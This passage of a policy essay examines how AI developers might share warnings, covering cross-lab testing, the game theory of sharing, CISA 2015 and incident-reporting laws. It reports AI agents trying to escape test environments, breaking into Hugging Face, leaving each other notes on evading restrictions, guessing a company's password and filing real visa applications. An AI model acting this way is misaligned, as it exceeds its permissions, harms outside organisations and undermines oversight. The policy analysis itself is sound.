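A sender can also help by describing the conditions that make the behaviour common. Free Press Journal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not finish the task any other way. At that rate, about 200 such runs would give a 95% chance of seeing an attempt. Some of OpenAI's trouble in May also began when agents could not complete tasks because they could not access the files they needed. A sender could advise other developers to check what their agents do when a task is impossible. Any developer could act on that advice, and it reveals hardly anything about the sender's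 model.

SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* argues that companies should also keep copies of the web pages and files an agent saw, because outside pages change or disappear. A full transcript would be better, but it can expose the victim. Anthropic planned to release one redacted transcript and said it could not yet publish the others without putting the affected organisations at risk. Irregular wants companies to agree on how to share transcripts before the next incident. That seems sensible, because lawyers are unlikely to settle the question in the week after a break-in.

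Developers would also need a way to decide which behaviour deserves a warning. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic actions, according to Free Press Journal, citing Axios. Most had caused no known harm. Sharing them all would make the few that matter hard to find. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the US security think tank IST, places three of the summer's incidents at Level 2 on its own scale for loss of control. If developers adopted a common scale like this, they could agree to report everything above a certain level immediately and summarise the rest each month.

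### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models before anything went wrong. Each ran its own tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. The tests covered misalignment, reasoning, following instructions, making up facts and resistance to jailbreaks, according to FoxxeLabs' *Cross lab safety evaluations expose misalignment detection gaps*. Both companies published their results that August.

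Neither company's models did better on everything. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, so they made fewer errors than OpenAI's reasoning models, which answered more questions.

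FoxxeLabs concludes that testing before release increasingly fails to predict how models behave in the real world. The exercise can't support that conclusion, because the two companies compared models in tests and did not measure how they behaved after release. It does show that competitors can give each other enough access to find faults, and can publish unflattering results.

It was also an exchange in which someone other than the model's owner judged its behaviour. The 2026 reports lack that outside judgement. Google says that Gemini stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, and Anthropic says that only its newest model did, but each company is describing its own models in different situations. If they ran each other's models through the same test, with the same clues that the target was real, they could compare how often each model stopped and how far it had gone by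 then.

But testing released models would have missed the worst case. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and few of its staff used. For a competitor to find the problem beforehand, OpenAI would have had to give that competitor access to one of its most secret projects. The exercise was also a one-time event arranged in advance, so it could not have replaced prompt warnings about an agent's recent actions.

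### The company at fault sends the warning

A developer that warns others about its own model, for example after the model breaks into a hospital's or competitor's computer systems, is reporting on itself rather than on a banned customer. It also holds nearly all the evidence, because only the developer and its contractors can read what the model was told and what it wrote. Other developers therefore depend on the company that would be hurt most by a full account.

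The companies' explanations show the difficulty. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and Google said that Gemini's behaviour was not a sign of misalignment. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes CNN's report of a Meta spokesperson blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. Each of these explanations may be right, and OpenAI was more critical of its own models. But a recipient should get the six facts in the table before the sender's explanation, because the explanation is most likely to reflect the sender's interests.

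A company can also decide in good faith that there is nothing to report. Google said it did not need to announce the Gemini incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google had made sure the three companies knew about them. Other developers would still have wanted to know that a model had guessed a real company's password before it stopped, and what made it stop.

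Outside investigators can correct for some of this if the company lets them see enough. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behaviour, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The notes in May, the alarm that staff set aside in June and the renewed break-in on 19 July all fell outside those dates, and most of what the public knows about these events comes from OpenAI.

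Some companies have disclosed incidents that were their own fault. Anthropic did so six days after finding its incidents, when no victim had complained and no newspaper had the story. It also urged other laboratories to search their own records. In September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour, and published six new cases with it. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* quotes an analyst who called this a step in the right direction but noted that the process was internal and voluntary.

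Outside organisations have often learned of an incident before the developer did. Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI understood that its own agents were responsible, Irregular told OpenAI about one set of incidents, and AISI told it about another. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* likewise credits independent researchers, victims and government testers, as well as the AI companies, with bringing the recent incidents to light, even though several jurisdictions already had legal reporting duties. Hugging Face, Irregular and AISI are not members of the Forum, so a channel limited to its six members leaves out some of the organisations best placed to send warnings.

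These senders have obligations of their own. Irregular's customers pay it, and it held back its public account until they had made their own statements. Developers' contracts could require any company that tests their models to tell all its other customers about a fault in its test environment within a day or two, without naming the developer whose model exposed it. Irregular could then have warned all its customers about its open internet connection as soon as it knew, without any developer first having to admit to a competitor that its model was involved.

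## Why would competitors share, and what holds them back?

A developer that warns a competitor pays for the investigation and the lawyers, and it may have to reveal how it detects misuse or admit that its own model misbehaved. The competitor's product becomes safer at almost no expense. A simple game-theoretic analysis shows when companies would share anyway.

### A warning that costs 2 and is worth 5

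Suppose a company loses 2 units by sending a warning and gains 5 by receiving one. Companies A and B have each found something they could warn the other about, and each decides whether to share it without knowing what the other will do.

| | Company B shares | Company B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Company A shares | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
| Company A keeps quiet | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Both get 0 |

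Company A and Company B face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each is 2 units better off keeping quiet, whatever the other does. If they make this choice only once, neither shares and both gain nothing, although each would have gained 3 if both had shared.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) reached a similar result in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, using a model in which firms also choose how much to spend on security. Sharing let each firm reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm had reason to withhold its own information and rely on the others' spending, so the economists concluded that sharing needs some further incentive.

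Playing repeatedly can provide one. Suppose each company shares as long as the other does, and stops for good if the other ever keeps quiet. Let d be what a unit received in the next round is worth today. It is less than 1 because people prefer benefits sooner and because the exchange might end. Sharing in every round is worth:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

A company that keeps quiet gets 5 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 3 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 5, which means d must be at least 0.4. This threshold is the sender's loss from a warning divided by the receiver's gain (2 ÷ 5), so sharing is easiest to sustain when the loss is small relative to the gain.

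The threshold can be even lower in a group. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum share, each receives five warnings worth 25 in total. If one message to everyone still costs 2, the threshold falls to 2 ÷ 25, or 0.08. But the cost probably rises with the number of recipients, since any of them could leak the warning. It is also harder to notice one silent member among six.

The exchange also has to be roughly balanced. A company that sends three warnings for every one it receives loses 6 to gain 5, so it would do better to leave. With these numbers, it breaks even when it sends 2.5 warnings for each one it receives. The developer with the best investigators may therefore have the least reason to take part, unless it also cares about the harm its warnings prevent.

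Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) were more optimistic about sharing between rivals in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. In their model, sharing was more valuable to larger firms and when customers could easily switch between the firms' products. This is encouraging for AI developers, which are large and sell similar products. Sharing also led firms to spend more on security, whereas in the model by Gordon and colleagues it led them to spend less. Both papers are theoretical, so they don't show which effect would be larger among AI companies.

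Companies have reason to share some warnings even without repeated exchanges, because the warnings also help the sender. The exchange on distillation is an example, because when one company catches a copier, it weakens a competitor that the other companies also face.

### Frequent warnings and rare ones

The value of d depends on how long the companies have to wait for the next round. Suppose a company values a benefit a year away at 80% of the same benefit today:

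| Time between warnings | d | Is it worth continuing to share? |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.996 | Yes, easily |
| One year | 0.80 | Yes |
| Four years | 0.41 | Barely |
| Five years | 0.33 | No |

Companies therefore have plenty of commercial reason to keep their promises when they exchange jailbreaks every week, but would have little if they exchanged only catastrophic warnings, about one every five years.

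If the companies treat both kinds of warning as part of one relationship, the weekly exchange can give them a reason to send the rare warning. At 3 units a week, the future exchange is worth 3d ÷ (1 − d), or about 700 units today. A company that expected to lose all of that by keeping quiet would rather send a catastrophic warning, even if it lost 600 units by doing so, compared with only 2 for a routine warning. This is a better argument for misuse sharing as groundwork than the usual one about contacts and signed agreements, because a company can have both and still say nothing.

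A company loses by keeping quiet only if the others find out. A company hiding a dangerous finding about its own model looks the same as one with nothing to report, so it can share a jailbreak every week and still withhold the one warning that would seriously hurt it. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss from keeping quiet falls from 700 units to 35, and the company will withhold any finding that would lose it more than 35 units if shared. The real chance may be much higher, since victims and outside testers exposed several of the 2026 break-ins, but nobody knows how many incidents stayed hidden.

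Punishing a silent company also hurts the company that punishes it. If Company B stops exchanging jailbreaks, it too loses 3 units a week, so it will be tempted to complain and carry on. A threat to suspend the exchange for three months would be more believable, but Company A would lose only about 38 units. Routine sharing can therefore make companies more willing to send warnings that do them moderate harm, but the most embarrassing warnings may still harm them too much to send.

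### What the lawyers worry about

One drawback of sharing a warning is the legal risk. Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging jailbreaks hardly restrains trade, and in 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

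Some AI warnings, such as those that reveal a future product, come closer to violating antitrust law. A warning about a customer becomes riskier if the companies agree in advance to all ban him, because that agreement could be an illegal boycott. Lantern's rule that each company must investigate for itself protects the user and also helps the companies show that they made separate decisions.

Privacy law matters most for warnings about people. The US Stored Communications Act limits what certain communications services can disclose, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot company counts as one. If it does, Company A could generally give Company B a customer's email address but not his messages, unless an exception applied. One exception covers emergencies involving a danger of death, but it allows the company to give the messages only to a government. Company A might then be free to show a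 would-be attacker's messages to the police but not to Company B. European law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and is especially strict about data on criminal offences.

Trade secrets are easier to protect, at least legally. A company can usually keep its rights in a secret it shares if recipients sign a confidentiality agreement. But if Company A shares how its detection system works, Company B's engineers can't forget it, and if they copy it, Company A may never be able to prove it.

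A warning about a company's own model is also a dated record that the company knew about a danger. If the model later injures someone, the victim's lawyers can ask a court to order the company to hand over the warning, and a regulator may want it too. A recipient that does nothing may also have to explain why. Lawyers may therefore prefer a vague phone call to a written report, although the recipient's engineers need the details.

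### What CISA 2015 protects

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) to remove these obstacles for one kind of information. The law is separate from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has the same initials.

The Act allows a company to share "cyber threat indicators" with other companies or the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law", according to the text on GovInfo, a US government website. This overrides American privacy laws that might otherwise forbid the sharing, but not European ones. The company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Recipients must follow any lawful restrictions the sender places on the information, such as a ban on passing it on.

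Under the same provisions, competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators for a cybersecurity purpose. But the Act does not permit boycotts or exchanges of price information or customer lists (Justia, *2019 US Code*, 2019). That exception could matter to AI developers, because two companies that compare all their customers might be exchanging customer lists. Sharing a few indicators from one banned account probably would not count.

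Under the Act's liability clause, "no cause of action shall lie or be maintained in any court" over sharing that follows the Act's rules, and courts must dismiss such cases promptly (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Protection from liability*, 2024). The Act also creates no duty to share information or to act on a warning, which should make companies less afraid of receiving one. Other laws could still impose such duties.

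Companies get further protection for information they give the federal government. Under the provisions on GovInfo, sharing it doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, and the public can't obtain it through freedom of information laws. Regulators can't use it to act against a company's lawful activities, although they can use it when writing cybersecurity rules. To be protected from lawsuits as well, the company generally has to send the information through a Department of Homeland Security process. An investigator who instead emails a friend at another agency might not be covered, but the Act still lets companies report suspected crimes in any way that was already lawful.

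The Act doesn't protect a company from liability for the incident itself. If Company A's agent breaks into a hospital and Company A sends Company B an indicator that qualifies for protection, the hospital can't sue over the sharing of that indicator, but it can still sue over the break-in. The Act therefore gives little reassurance to a company worried mainly about being sued over the incident.

### Would the Act cover the two harder warnings?

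This depends on the definitions on GovInfo. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm caused by an incident. A cybersecurity threat is an action "on or through an information system" that may result in an unauthorised effort to damage the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The company must also share for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a system or its information.

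Here is how those definitions would probably apply to six warnings. No court appears to have decided any of these questions for AI models.

| Warning | Is it covered? |
|---|---|
| The internet address of a server spreading malware that a model wrote | Yes |
| A jailbreak that makes a model write working malware | Probably |
| A jailbreak that makes a model give instructions for a biological weapon | Doubtful |
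| The name of a paying customer who asks how to make a virus more dangerous | Almost certainly not |
| A report that a model broke into another company's computers | Yes, for most of the technical details |
| A report that a model lied to its testers but entered no system without permission | Probably not |

The paying customer fails the test because he intends to harm people. He uses an information system to ask his questions, but he is not trying to damage one, and Company A would share his name to protect the public. Arguing that he lost his authorisation by breaking Company A's rules would not help, because the Act excludes any action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". A laboratory's business contract might not count as consumer terms, but the laboratory's questions about biological viruses would still not threaten a computer.

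One clause of the Act lets federal agencies use cyber threat indicators to prevent a specific threat of death or serious harm, including a terrorist attack or the use of a weapon of mass destruction. The clause applies only to information that already qualifies as an indicator, so the Act is narrower than this wording suggests. If a hacker's files happened to reveal a plan to release a virus, officials could act on them, but the clause does not make a list of questions about viruses an indicator.

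If the customer had used a stolen access key, Company A could share details of the theft. It might also be able to name him, because his identity would be directly related to it. His questions about viruses probably would not be, so Company A might have to leave them out, even though they were the reason for concern. Company A could much more easily report someone planning to kill people by attacking the computers that run a power grid. The Act can therefore help with some catastrophic misuse, depending on the weapon involved.

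Dangerous model behaviour fits the definitions better, because they refer to "an action" without requiring a human to take it. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face therefore very likely qualifies as a cybersecurity threat, and OpenAI could have shared the flaws that the agents exploited, the addresses they used and the harm they caused. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model's written reasoning. A lawyer could argue that it does, because other companies need the reasoning to recognise the same behaviour, or that it doesn't, because the reasoning only explains a threat the technical details already describe.

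The Act's protection also depends on who receives the information. The definition of a private entity on GovInfo includes companies and non-profits, so it would cover Hugging Face and the Forum. It excludes foreign powers, including foreign governments, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of the UK government. A US developer that warned the institute about a model therefore could not rely on the Act's protection. It could still send the warning if no other law prevented it.

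Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks. He thinks the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the law would benefit from new ones for things like distillation attacks. The Act fits distillation awkwardly because distillation may not damage any system. Adding it would help companies protect their models, but it would not help them share a warning about a biological virus.

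### Two lapses and a December deadline

Congress originally gave the Act ten years. It expired at the end of September 2025, as a government shutdown began. Since then, Congress has renewed it only for short periods, always as part of a spending bill:

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
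| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another extension |

Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* both note that the extensions they describe left the law's substance unchanged. The February 2026 renewal also applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Companies could not have known during the first lapse that Congress would later cover it retroactively.

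A long-term renewal of the law has support in both parties. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, has sponsored two bipartisan bills to extend it through fiscal 2035, and the House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a similar bill from Andrew Garbarino, a Republican. But Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, has blocked a long-term extension. He told Roll Call he would support renewal if it included an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

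The defence policy bill that the House passed could extend the Act despite his opposition. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that Section 1706 would extend it through 2035, define AI, update the government's sharing procedures and address the use of AI for cybersecurity. In November, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep the section. Because the section's additions concern cybersecurity, the Act probably still would not cover a warning about a biological weapon.

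On 3 December 2026, eight days before the deadline, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining the defence bill with temporary government funding. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the text of a deal was still to come, so it was uncertain whether the package would include Section 1706. The funding might run only into late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. If Congress merely attached the Act to that funding again, companies would face another deadline in the spring.

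Paul's position will weaken in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) points out that spending bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, co-sponsored one of his bills. A long renewal therefore looks more likely in 2027 than it did in 2026, even if the December package leaves it out.

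### Should Congress widen the immunity?

Congress could extend the Act's protections to warnings about biological weapons and dangerous models. Companies would then risk less by sharing, which makes cooperation easier in the game above. If a company's lawyers are withholding the name of someone who seems to be preparing an attack, protecting the company from lawsuits is an obvious thing to try.

But the lapses are a reason to doubt that a lack of immunity is the main obstacle to sharing. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* judged that the 2025 lapse had only a limited effect on sharing. Daniel had not seen much change either, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or sharing more. A few weeks without protection are a weak test, though, because companies may have expected Congress to restore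 it. They also already had contracts and working relationships, which AI developers are still building.

Industry groups disagree. In a July letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), several associations warned that another lapse would undermine existing sharing practices and a new government programme for finding and fixing software flaws. The associations represent companies that benefit from immunity, but legal certainty may well matter more to a company deciding whether to join a new programme than to one that has shared for years.

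The strongest objection is that companies may wrongly accuse people. When a company mistakenly reports an internet address as malicious, the usual harm is that someone can't reach a website for a while. A mistaken warning about a biological weapon could lead several companies to close a virologist's accounts and bring the police to her laboratory. As the earlier example of repeated mistakes showed, such warnings could name far more innocent people than people planning attacks. If Congress barred lawsuits over these warnings, the wrongly accused would lose one of their few ways to get compensation or find out who had accused them.

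Immunity could also make it easier for the government to get private conversations. Police normally need a warrant to make a company hand over someone's messages, but a company that faces no legal risk may volunteer them when an official asks. Paul's amendment is about pressure on social media companies, and his critics may be right that he is holding up a useful law to get it. Still, people tell chatbots about their health, their politics and their worst thoughts, so informal pressure on AI companies is at least as dangerous.

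Competitors could also misuse a broad exemption from antitrust law. Large developers might label a smaller rival's model dangerous and agree not to deal with any company that used it. Any expanded exemption should keep the present ban on boycotts and the limits on exchanging customer lists and prices.

Wider immunity might also do little to encourage warnings about a company's own model, since the Act already covers most of what a break-in report would contain and victims could still sue over the break-in. Congress could protect the company from those lawsuits too, but then the company would have less reason to prevent break-ins. A more limited rule could stop victims from using the warning as evidence but let them prove their case in other ways. The company could then send a warning with less legal risk and would still have reason to prevent harm.

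Companies could get some of the certainty they want without a new law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan to cooperate, and the Forum's director has already asked for clearer guidance on antitrust. For warnings about people, Congress could protect only those that involve "a specific threat of death", a phrase already in the Act. It could also require companies to have a person review each warning before sending it and to send corrections to every recipient, and it could deny protection to companies that knowingly share false information.

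## Would compulsory reporting or a government clearinghouse work better?

A company might send a warning against its own interest if the law required it. California already requires AI developers to report some incidents, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has rules for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. These laws require developers to report to a government, but they don't require anyone to tell other developers. The US government has opened a clearinghouse for warnings that involve AI, but it deals with a different problem.

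### Three laws and who hears the news

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and its Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same events | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious cybersecurity breaches |
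| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Do other developers learn of it? | Only from an anonymised annual summary | Only from what the office publishes | Not routinely |

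CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* and METR both compare these deadlines. The EU's deadlines are in a code that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. After the first report, a developer has to send updates every four weeks and then a final report, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety.

Other developers are unlikely to see a report made under SB 53. California officials may pass one to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, according to the law's text on CounselStack, a legal website. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The law also exempts reports from public records requests, so other developers can't get them that way. A federal agency that received a report could warn other developers, but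 SB 53 doesn't require it to.

Most of the triggers also require that harm has already happened. A customer who is collecting instructions for a biological weapon hasn't hurt anyone yet, so a developer could ban him without having to report anything. Dangerous model behaviour can fall outside the definitions too. In California, losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it met another part of the definition. The part about deception excludes tests designed to provoke it and requires a materially higher catastrophic risk, which lawyers could still be disputing after the 15-day reporting deadline.

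Governments can take years to define what must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

California may shorten its deadline. A panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A shorter deadline would matter for information that goes out of date quickly, such as the internet address of a hacked server. By the formula in the first section, an address would keep about half of its value after 48 hours, 38% after New York's 72 hours and none after 15 days.

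But the deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before any legal deadline would have started, so a shorter deadline would have saved a few days at most.

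The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would create new federal duties and override state rules on incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that the override doesn't depend on the new duties. If a court struck down the duties, the override could survive, and developers could have to report less than they do now.

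### What Gold Eagle handles

In July 2026, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws discovered by AI. The Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA manage it, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several models may find the same flaw.

Suppose Company A's model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to store patient records. Company A can send the details to Gold Eagle, which checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. Gold Eagle then contacts the program's maker through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, helps decide how urgent the repair is, and helps get the repaired version to the hospitals. Companies take part voluntarily.

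Gold Eagle does not cover warnings about people who misuse AI models or about models that act dangerously. It also doesn't cover attacks in progress, which companies should keep reporting in the usual ways. In the Hugging Face case, it could have handled the flaw in the server software that OpenAI's agents exploited, but OpenAI told the software's maker about it within a day anyway. Gold Eagle would not have covered the news that the agents were leaving each other notes about getting around their restrictions.

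Parts of its design would suit jailbreaks, since several developers may discover the same one and recipients don't want duplicate reports. But a software flaw has an obvious owner who can repair it, while nobody has the same clear responsibility for dealing with a customer who may be planning an attack, so a clearinghouse for that kind of warning would also have to decide who should act.

### The federal task force

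In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident led to the first action by President Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for developers to disclose incidents.

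The next day, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published guidance for incidents that occur while companies train and test AI agents. The guidance contains ten voluntary practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, including shutting down unwanted behaviour, checking that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

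The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has put in place. Hoefer notes that such an incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for each other in May would probably have qualified, almost two months before the agents reached Hugging Face. The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. It is therefore much better suited to early warnings about models than California's law, but companies are free to ignore it.

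It doesn't cover customers who misuse a model, because in those cases the model is following someone's instructions. It also sets up channels to the three agencies, not to other developers. An agency could turn a report into a warning for everyone, but developers would need to know how much of their report the agency would pass on.

The task force discussed the subject again on 12 November. According to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Members also discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

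Bloomberg's account, relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, adds that, according to an unnamed official, the task force had asked government agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. It is unclear who would get this relief, since Reuters mentioned infrastructure operators and Bloomberg mentioned AI companies. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) stresses that Reuters described a discussion, not a new rule or legal protection.

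A lawyer at an AI company would probably not rely on this yet. A month earlier, the same task force had threatened companies with unspecified consequences. Federal agencies also can't stop a state from suing, and the week after the meeting California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks.

On 3 December, the task force met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The published milestones included no deadline for reporting incidents to the government or to one another.

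### A sharing centre and a standards body

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. CISA, which is part of that department, already works with other industries' centres, so it would be a natural organiser. But Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported that the task force did not include CISA, and experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

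The plan described the centre as a way to share AI security threats across critical infrastructure. A power company might learn from it that criminals were using a model to attack control systems. It is less clear whether the centre would accept a warning about a customer's interest in biological viruses, or whether one developer could use it to tell another that its agents had misbehaved. The White House could settle both questions in the centre's charter before anyone builds it.

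Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives its tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

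The companies are modeling their planned authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel firms, and most brokers who deal with the public have to belong to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises it. The planned authority has no such supervisor, and its founders have not said how it would enforce anything. They first wanted federal oversight, but the executive order this required didn't win enough support inside the administration.

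A common standard could still help. If the authority required members to report a break-in to one another within 48 hours, a company would at least know when it had broken a promise. Without penalties or inspections, though, the authority would depend on the same incentives as the Frontier Model Forum does.

### Does a duty to report make companies less candid?

The Frontier Model Forum thinks compulsory reporting can discourage voluntary sharing. If an engineer at Company A saw an agent try and fail to leave its test environment, she could describe the attempt to the other members that afternoon. But if the law treated failed attempts as reportable incidents, her message would be evidence that the period for telling the government had already started. Company A's lawyers would probably ask her to wait until they had decided whether the attempt counted. The Forum therefore wants to ensure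 that taking part in an exchange doesn't trigger a duty to report.

It raises other objections to broad reporting duties. Officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. Companies that have to explain an incident within days may guess at its cause. A government may also collect reports without the staff to act on them. The EU's code partly answers the objection about deadlines by letting a company send a short first report and explain the cause later.

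The argument for compulsion is that voluntary channels fail when disclosure hurts the sender. In the earlier example, a company that withholds information has a 5% chance of being caught and losing an exchange worth 700 units. That is an expected loss of 35 units, so the company would keep quiet whenever sharing would set it back by more than that.

A fine could change this, but it would have to be at least 1,300 units to make the company send a warning that would cost it 100. With the 700 the company already stands to lose if caught, that makes a 5% chance of losing 2,000, which is an expected loss of 100. California caps its penalties at $1 million per violation, which is very little for the largest developers. Making discovery more likely works better. If the chance of being caught rose from 5% to 15%, the company would expect to lose 105 units by staying silent, and would report without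 any fine.

Newsom's panel proposed state licensing for independent auditors and protections for contractors and former employees who report safety problems. Both could make a hidden incident more likely to come to light. Auditors chosen by developers are not completely independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The panel therefore suggested that the state might assign the auditors itself. This could do more to expose a hidden incident than cutting the reporting deadline to 48 hours.

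Events in 2026 give some support to each side. Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications. But Reuters noted that developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. Neither fact directly tests the Forum's claim, because the public doesn't know how many messages lawyers stopped engineers from sending.

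Requiring reports of only the worst events could reconcile the two arguments. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would make companies report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would stay voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favours a mixture of reporting methods, along with an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents.

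Researchers disagree about whether reporting rules should cover near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts an event that could have caused harm as an incident, even if it didn't. GovAI has recommended that governments extend their reporting rules to near misses and encourage companies to report them early and candidly. The Forum prefers voluntary channels for most of them. But companies mainly worry about what the recipient can do with their reports, and a government can require reports while promising not to base punishment on them.

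### How pilots report their own mistakes

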